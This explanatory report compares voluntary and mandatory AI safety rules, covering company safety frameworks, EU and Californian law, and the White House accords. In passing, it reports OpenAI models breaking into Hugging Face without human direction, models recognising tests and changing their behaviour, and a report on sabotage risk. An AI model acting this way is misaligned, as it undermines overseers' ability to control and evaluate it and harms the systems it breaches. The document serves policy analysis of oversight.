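# Voluntary and mandatory rules for safe AI development, and how company safety frameworks shape government policy

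## What do "voluntary" and "mandatory" mean in AI policy?

AI policy covers the promises, plans and laws that companies and governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their models can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and some of the same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon.

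A government can encourage AI companies to work safely or require them to. Encouragement usually produces a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. A government that requires safe practices imposes a mandate, a legal duty that a public body or court can enforce with penalties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements.

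### The documents

A principle states an aim and leaves the means open. The headings in the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, "Safety", "Security" and "Trust", are principles. The eight voluntary commitments under those headings are more specific. In one, companies promise to have people inside and outside the firm probe each major new model for dangerous abilities and weak points, which the industry calls red-teaming.

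A company safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

A national AI strategy sets out a country's goals for AI and how its government plans to achieve them, as the United Kingdom's ten-year National AI Strategy did in 2021. A strategy by itself doesn't bind companies, but a statute does, because a legislature has passed it into law. *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A code of practice explains in more detail how to meet a broader duty. For example, developers can follow the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply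 with the EU AI Act.

The labels "voluntary" and "mandatory" are a poor guide to how tightly a document binds developers, because many policy instruments fall somewhere between the two. Signing the EU code is optional, but developers who don't sign must still show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53 is a statute, but it requires each large developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous.

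### Five questions

Five questions help to place an instrument on the scale from voluntary to mandatory: who writes the content, whom it covers, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and who may change the text.

Whoever writes the rules decides what their vague words mean. A company that writes its own framework decides which risks count as severe and how much testing is enough. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

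A voluntary commitment applies only to the organisations that make it. Sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (the Seoul commitments), which placed no obligations on other developers. A commitment also may not cover all of a company's work. Where the White House commitments of 2023 mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the most advanced one the company already had. A law applies to everyone who meets its definitions, whether or not they agree to it, but those definitions can also be narrow. California's main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

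In the loosest arrangement, companies check themselves. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing their models. An external audit, in which people from outside the company check its safety controls, goes further. The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A regulator with legal powers can check models without the company's agreement. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict access to them.

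Penalties vary even more. President Donald Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no mechanism for enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Californian and EU rules are both mandatory, but their maximum penalties differ widely. In California, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

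Under ordinary law, a company that has promised nothing can still be sued or prosecuted if its product does harm. But Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, or to establish which of several firms is responsible.

Voluntary and mandatory rules differ in who can change them. A company can revise its own voluntary framework whenever it likes. The Seoul signatories kept that freedom but promised to explain their changes publicly. California also lets developers revise their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and only the legislature can amend the duty to have a framework. Freedom to revise is useful because models improve from month to month, while a major law can take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A company may need to replace a test that has stopped working,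 but it can use the same freedom to drop a promise that has become expensive.

Instruments can also move along the scale. In 2023 the companies said they intended their White House commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord contains a softer version of this idea, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

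### One promise in three forms

Take an invented promise: "We will test each model for weapons knowledge before release." The wording can stay the same while its standing changes.

| | Company pledge | Pledge to a government | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content? | The company | The company and officials, by negotiation | Legislators, or a regulator acting under a statute |
| Whom does it cover? | That company | The companies that sign | Every developer that fits the legal definition |
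| Who checks? | The company's own staff, unless it invites outsiders | Officials or auditors, as far as the pledge gives them access | A public body, as far as the statute gives it powers |
| What follows a breach? | Bad publicity, and perhaps the loss of staff or customers | The same, plus the displeasure of the government | A fine, a court order or a limit on sales |
| Who may change the text? | The company, at any time | The parties together, though a company can withdraw | The legislature, or the regulator by a set procedure |

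Suppose the promised tests would take six weeks and a rival is about to release a comparable model. If the promise is a company pledge, the managers can rewrite it immediately, and outsiders may find out only by comparing the old and new versions. If the company made the promise to a government, the managers would have to explain themselves to officials whose goodwill they may need for a contract or a permit. That can put pressure on the company, but only if the officials care about the promise and someone tells them it was broken. If the law requires the tests, the managers must either argue that the new system is not a "model" under the statute or risk the penalty. Some companies might take that risk if the penalty is small and the market is large.

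The promise has the same gaps in all three columns. "Before release" excludes models that the company uses only in-house. The wording doesn't specify how hard the testers must try. A company could also find that its model gives competent instructions for making a nerve agent and release it anyway without breaking the promise, because the promise doesn't require any action based on the result. How binding a rule is doesn't determine how much it requires, so a strict company pledge can require more of a developer than a loose statute does.

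### Which risks, and who knows about them

Voluntary and mandatory rules focus on three dangers: a model might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out or assist a cyberattack, or escape the control of the people responsible for it. California bases its definition of "catastrophic risk" largely on these dangers, and counts only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The 2023 White House commitments also called for attention to weapons, cyber capabilities and models' ability to copy themselves. European law also requires developers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

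The evidence differs for each danger. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give a novice meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests did not show that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses of actual cases in which malicious actors and state-associated groups used AI tools in cyberattacks. A prominent example of loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, without human direction, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

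The European Union learned of that break-in from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who leads on the AI Act in the European Parliament, publicly complained about this, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. According to a *New York Times* account that Duball relays, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the break-in, and the company ignored them.

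Developers know more than governments about these risks because they have the training data, their own test results and records of what went wrong during development. They keep much of this private, partly to protect trade secrets and partly for security. They also use models internally that are more capable than any on sale. An outside scientist who doubts a company's results cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a regulator with a right to inspect this information needs staff who can interpret it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before its new powers were due to begin.

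Developers' own knowledge is also limited. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. If a law requires a company to hand over its test results, the regulator also receives any mistakes in them. The developer still has a lasting advantage because it holds the model and can keep testing it, while a government must first get permission or pass a law.

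### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven US companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and eight more companies join them in September.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 21, 2024: The British and South Korean governments announce the Seoul commitments, with 16 signatories.
- July 10, 2025: The European Commission publishes the EU Code of Practice, three weeks before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models begin to apply.
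- September 29, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Goodwin records in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).
- August 2, 2026: The EU's rules on AI models become enforceable, the subject of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX sign the White House accord.
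- December 3, 2026: The White House announces the dates that the six companies have accepted for carrying out the accord, in a statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.

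## How does a company safety framework work?

The core of a company safety framework is a set of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply a specified safeguard if it finds that a model has a specified dangerous ability. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Other developers followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on the companies' documents. The design they borrowed comes from versions 1.0 to 2.2 of the RSP, which applied until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

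Anthropic was trying to write rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Language models in 2023 were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and each new ability has brought new risks, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it explained the rewrite. Putting the heaviest safeguards on every model would waste money on harmless ones, but a company that waited for proof of harm might act too late. An if-then commitment delays the heaviest safeguards until a model is dangerous enough to justify the expense.

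### From a named risk to a pause

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name a risk. Anthropic considered only catastrophes, by which it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.
2. Set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.
3. Test the model at regular intervals, during training as well as before release.
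4. Compare the results with the threshold. From version 2.0 onwards, the company had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed.
5. Apply the safeguard that goes with the threshold.
6. Pause training or delay the release if the safeguard isn't ready.

Tests are hard to time because a model can keep improving between them. Anthropic (2023) tied its schedule to "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. It also aimed for tests that would trigger while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

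Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, and the company sets its warning test to trigger at 100, which leaves a sixfold buffer. The company tests after every fourfold increase in compute, so a model that doesn't trigger the test at 99 units is next tested at 396. It triggers the test then, before reaching 600. For this to work, the buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests.

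In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called its own promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 1.0 of the RSP also included a promise to plan the company's finances so that it could afford a pause.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, at ASL-1. It put models with early signs of danger at ASL-2. One example was a model that gives information about biological weapons that a search engine wouldn't, but too unreliably for the information to be useful. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at this level. ASL-3 was for models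 that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed a low-level ability to act on their own.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the meaning of an AI Safety Level (ASL) from a class of model to a set of safeguards. Each level had a Deployment Standard, which covered how people used the model, and a Security Standard, which protected the model from theft. A capability threshold could require one standard without the other. For example, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

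Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with germs that already exist, the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It initially guessed that ASL-4 security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively costly for a foreign state, even one with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself.

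In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Detailed rules written in 2023 would probably have been wrong, but postponing them meant that Anthropic would write the rules that were most expensive to follow just before it needed them, when it had the most to lose from making them strict.

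### One threshold: help with weapons

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, sets a threshold called CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy compares this with what the same people could have done using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. If the baseline included the latest chatbots instead, each company could cite its rivals' models as a reason to treat its own as harmless.

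Anthropic began with a quick check. It ran a full assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Staff then had to work out how an attacker might use the model, test it for the necessary skills and estimate how much it might improve before the next round. They tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because a thief could remove that training and a user might get around it with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak.

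If the assessment could not show that the model was far enough below CBRN-3, Anthropic had to meet both ASL-3 standards. It also had to check that the model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic expected to require those at CBRN-4, where a model could raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme.

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard called for several layers of defence, continuous monitoring and quick repairs when someone got past the defences. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, kept on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), included automatic filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and vetting for customers who need looser limits. The standard also required red-teamers to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability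 to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.2 set no pass mark or minimum number of hours for this exercise. In version 1.0, Anthropic had expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on attempts in each topic.

Filters on Anthropic's servers cannot stop someone who has stolen the model weights and runs the model elsewhere. The ASL-3 Security Standard was therefore meant to keep out criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and most other thieves. It did not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten exceptionally well-resourced non-state groups, or insiders with continuing access to the weights. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

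Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a required safeguard was missing, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. The company thought withdrawal or deletion "should rarely be necessary".

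### Who decides

A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer ran the policy day to day, made sure there were enough resources, reviewed major contracts and settled what unclear passages meant. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was below a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic also consulted the Trust on changes to the policy, which the board had to approve. The policy did not require either body to approve individual releases, so the people responsible for the company's commercial success also judged whether its products were too dangerous to release.

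Other staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and a report about the officer could go to a board member. Anthropic promised to protect people who made reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised to tell the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions had been right.

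### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in the weapons category if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That is close to Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold. OpenAI also has thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anthropic was still studying in version 2.2 of its framework. Anthropic included nuclear weapons, which OpenAI lists only as a subject for research.

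In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm.

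The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. At OpenAI, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The 2025 text specifies no safeguards for the Critical level, but OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified some. This gap became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the general release of a model that reaches a threshold.

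Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor was less careful. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set tighter conditions. It must confirm that a rival has actually released a model past such a threshold without equivalent protection, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic's footnote made all its commitments conditional in principle, although many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding.

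All three companies leave the final decision to insiders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leaders, recommends what to do. The chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promised independent testing only where it considers this warranted and finds it "available and feasible". Google DeepMind also decides for itself when to bring in outside testers. OpenAI went beyond its written promise in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

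### What Anthropic hoped to achieve

Anthropic said it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) partly to put pressure on itself. If a model could not launch without a safeguard, teams across a growing company would have to treat the safeguard as urgent. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and compete to be safer, and that the shared practices would become industry standards or laws.

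Anthropic also wanted to use its thresholds to build agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. Finally, it expected the highest levels to require protection that no company could provide alone, for instance against misuse by foreign states. It hoped that by the time models reached those levels, governments would see the danger and help.

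Anthropic could control only the pressure on its own staff. Its other hopes depended on rivals and governments, and the agreement it hoped for also required test results clear enough to convince people with commercial or political reasons to doubt them.

### When tests can't settle the question

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework set a definite threshold for early signs that a model could survive and spread without human help. It listed five sample tasks, one of which was to add a feature to an existing piece of software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The test was deliberately cautious. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing a task, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

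An outsider with access to the model could repeat such a test and check the company's answer. But Anthropic considered the tasks placeholders, and in October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger long before any real danger. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold. The new method could incorporate better tests as they were developed, but an outsider would find it harder to prove the company wrong.

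A company's tests may not settle how risky a model is. Anthropic reported this problem with biological weapons and called it a "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests could not show that the risk was high, because a model may answer written questions well without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

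Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguard when in doubt, and Anthropic did so in May 2025. This rule protects the public when a company is uncertain about its own model, provided the company admits its uncertainty. It does much less to persuade others that the danger is real. A government considering a costly law will want stronger evidence than a company's statement that it could not rule the danger out.

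A test can also underestimate a model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small.

Unclear results are a particular problem when the company that interprets them also pays for the safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that if crossing a threshold leads to expensive measures or a pause, a developer has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out that it could, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Although Anthropic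 judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work.

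## Why encourage safe development instead of requiring it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. Supporters of voluntary rules accept this, at least for now, because they doubt that governments could do better. The White House accord of September 2026 gave them something to defend. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute two weeks after the signing, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

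Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, has argued the opposite case at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Shortly before the accord, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) stressed the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. After the accord, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

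Most people in this debate want some rules, but not a licence for every model. They disagree about how much a government can usefully put into law yet, and about who should bear the consequences if it misjudges this.

### Who knows enough to write the rules?

One argument for voluntary rules is that AI developers have expertise that governments lack. President Trump gave the simplest version when he told reporters that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them (Duball). *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the argument more fully in its defense of private standards, which are specifications that companies, researchers and civil-society groups agree on together and that each firm may adopt or ignore. People who build AI systems see the failures first and learn which repairs work in practice. Governments struggle to hire them because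 a new PhD in the field can earn up to $800,000 a year in industry. A handful of generalists also couldn't cover every use of AI, from hospitals to self-driving cars.

A government that gets a technical rule wrong makes everyone follow the mistake. Mueller and Yoo point to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government design for encryption hardware that would have let the police read protected messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years. If the law had required everyone to use the chip, those flaws would have done far more damage.

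However, the company that knows a model best may not judge it fairly. Mueller and Yoo concede that the people with the most expertise often have different interests from the public. They propose bringing outsiders into the process. This makes their article an awkward defence of company safety frameworks, because a developer writes, interprets and amends its framework alone, whereas Mueller and Yoo want developers to have to negotiate standards with their critics.

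*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, including European law and the American system for approving medical devices. Rost rated the institutional design of frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest of the six, although these commitments govern the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

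If officials know too little to design good tests, that is also an argument for laws that require companies to tell them more.

### Laws that go out of date

When the White House announced its first voluntary commitments in July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023) praised their speed. Governments and companies can create and refine "soft law", meaning promises and guidelines without legal force, much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. City Journal approvingly quotes the view of Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline".

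There is some evidence that fixed rules for AI become outdated quickly. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that earlier AI proposals from a House task force were already obsolete, partly because the technology had changed. Anthropic also gave up its fixed tests after thirteen months. If Congress had copied those tests into a statute, it would have had to amend the statute or leave companies running tests that their designer no longer trusted.

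Critics reply that companies can easily abandon their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* alleges that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The group campaigns for federal legislation, and a company may change its framework to correct an error. But because companies write and revise their own frameworks, a reader who trusts neither them nor their critics has no independent rule to hold them to.

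Wheeler (2026) accepts part of the argument about speed, warning in *Governing the AI Transition* that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. He still considers legislation important because companies that face no rules can act unilaterally in their own interest. A legislature can limit the risk of outdated rules by keeping technical detail out of the statute, as the EU did with its code of practice and California did with its company-written frameworks.

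### Tests that nobody fully trusts

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, doubts that governments can make a model's release depend on a safety test. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, he argues that the risks are too broad, the uses too flexible and the pace of the technology too fast for such tests to work well. Mueller and Yoo contrast AI with air pollution. A regulator can set a numerical limit on a factory's emissions and let the factory decide how to meet it, but many of the risks of AI have no such number.

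A legal pass mark would have required a yes-or-no verdict from Anthropic's ambiguous results on biological weapons. Lawmakers might set the mark so strictly that it keeps harmless models off the market, or so loosely that it gives a dangerous model official approval. The deeper problem, according to Rost, is that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even inspectors with full access to the weights and training records may not learn what they need to know.

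But voluntary if-then commitments rely on the same uncertain tests, so poor tests make both voluntary and mandatory rules less reliable. If anything, a company under commercial pressure has more freedom to interpret an unclear result in its own favour when nobody can overrule it.

A law also doesn't have to depend on a test result. Despite his doubts, Koonin would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, red-team findings, safety evaluations and incidents. A designated government body would have confidential access to these records and could require a company to reduce a risk before it became a public crisis. He warns that such requirements can become "compliance theater", in which companies fill in forms without learning anything.

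A duty to publish and report is a light burden because it leaves the hard decisions to the company, but that is also its main weakness. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company could comply by accurately describing a weak safety programme.

### Trying methods before requiring them

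A voluntary system lets several methods compete. In the 1990s, Mueller and Yoo recall, many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew tired of slow debates at one standards body and helped found another. If a regulator had chosen a method early, it might have chosen badly, and companies would have had to follow that choice until the regulator changed it.

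*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* makes the same case, drawing on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry groups can use companies' expertise and resources to reduce risk without burdening them excessively. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, proposes a more formal arrangement for the most advanced models. An independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits.

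The comparison with Wi-Fi is flawed because people notice when their connection keeps dropping and can buy a different product. An AI company's customers can't tell whether it properly tested if its models could help someone make biological weapons, and most of the people a bad test would endanger aren't its customers. Competition between safety methods could therefore favour the cheapest one. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some standards cost a company money without bringing it any immediate benefit, and that critics of self-regulation expect "ethics washing", in which companies make ethical promises but change little.

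One argument for encouraging safe development is that companies will adopt serious standards if they fear a strict law. On this view, weak self-regulation invites public anger and then such a law, so a government should keep watching companies and keep the threat credible. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concluded that the White House accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

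But voluntary rules may also make the threat of a law less credible. When the first White House commitments appeared, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) asked whether they would be a "building block" for regulation or a "blocker". *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from the newsletter fathomai, argues that self-regulation can weaken political support for a law by creating an appearance of accountability. Some supporters openly treat this as an attraction. City Journal, which thinks self-regulation is the best way to protect the public without stifling innovation, recommended Gavoor's plan to technology executives as close to "a get-out-of-jail-free card". Promising companies that no law will come undermines the threat that is supposed to keep them honest.

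Governments can also experiment with binding rules. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes American states as laboratories for different approaches to AI legislation. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that conflicting state rules create high compliance costs, and that one strict state can set the standard for the whole country. These problems are a good reason to pass a single federal law, but a much weaker reason to have no law.

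### Small companies and large ones

Some compliance costs are the same for every company. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, and 20% at one with $10 million. Mueller and Yoo argue that vague rules are also hard on small firms, because large ones can afford specialists to work out what the law requires. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents this as a historical pattern in which a new technology causes wonder and then fear, and the laws that follow entrench the dominant companies.

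The burden on small developers is a serious objection to a law that covers every AI developer, but current frontier laws mostly avoid this problem. California's law, for example, exempts developers below a revenue threshold from its main duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, none of which is a small business. A small company could still train a dangerous model without facing those duties, and lawmakers may need to change the threshold as training gets cheaper.

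Voluntary systems don't necessarily help small firms either. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large company can push for a standard that raises its rivals' costs. The least careful developer can also choose not to take part. For example, a seventh company could build models that match those of the six that signed the White House accord, and skip the audits without breaking any promise.

### The international race

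Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that regulation should support the creation of AI "rather than strangle it". According to Computer Weekly, he also criticised foreign governments that were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Koonin makes the strongest case for encouraging safe development instead of requiring it. A large training run is harder for inspectors to find than a uranium enrichment plant, because it can look like weather forecasting on rented computers. Researchers publish many of the methods, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds. No country could therefore be sure that its rivals were obeying a common limit, and each would have military and economic reasons to cheat. Strict rules would then slow only the countries that obeyed them. Koonin calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic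 abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He would rather the leading developers work in democracies, under some duty of openness, than lose their lead to developers who answer to nobody.

Koonin's evidence counts more strongly against a global treaty than against a national law. He suggests that a developer could move abroad if it found domestic supervision intolerable, but it would still face European rules if it sold its models in Europe. He also writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That may be enough to build a capable model, but few organisations can afford to train a leading one.

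Six weeks of testing delays a release equally whether a company has promised it or the law requires it, which also weakens the argument about the race. If that delay would make the United States lose its lead, voluntary rules would protect the lead only if companies dropped them when a rival got close, which is what critics of voluntary rules fear. A law can add further delays, particularly if companies have to wait for an official decision before each release. The race is therefore a stronger reason to avoid licensing than to avoid requiring companies to keep records.

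### Does regulation slow progress, and can regulators learn?

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Both sides have little evidence on whether regulation slows progress. Koonin reasons from arms control and climate agreements, and Mueller and Yoo reason from older digital technologies. California's law has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to see whether it has delayed anything.

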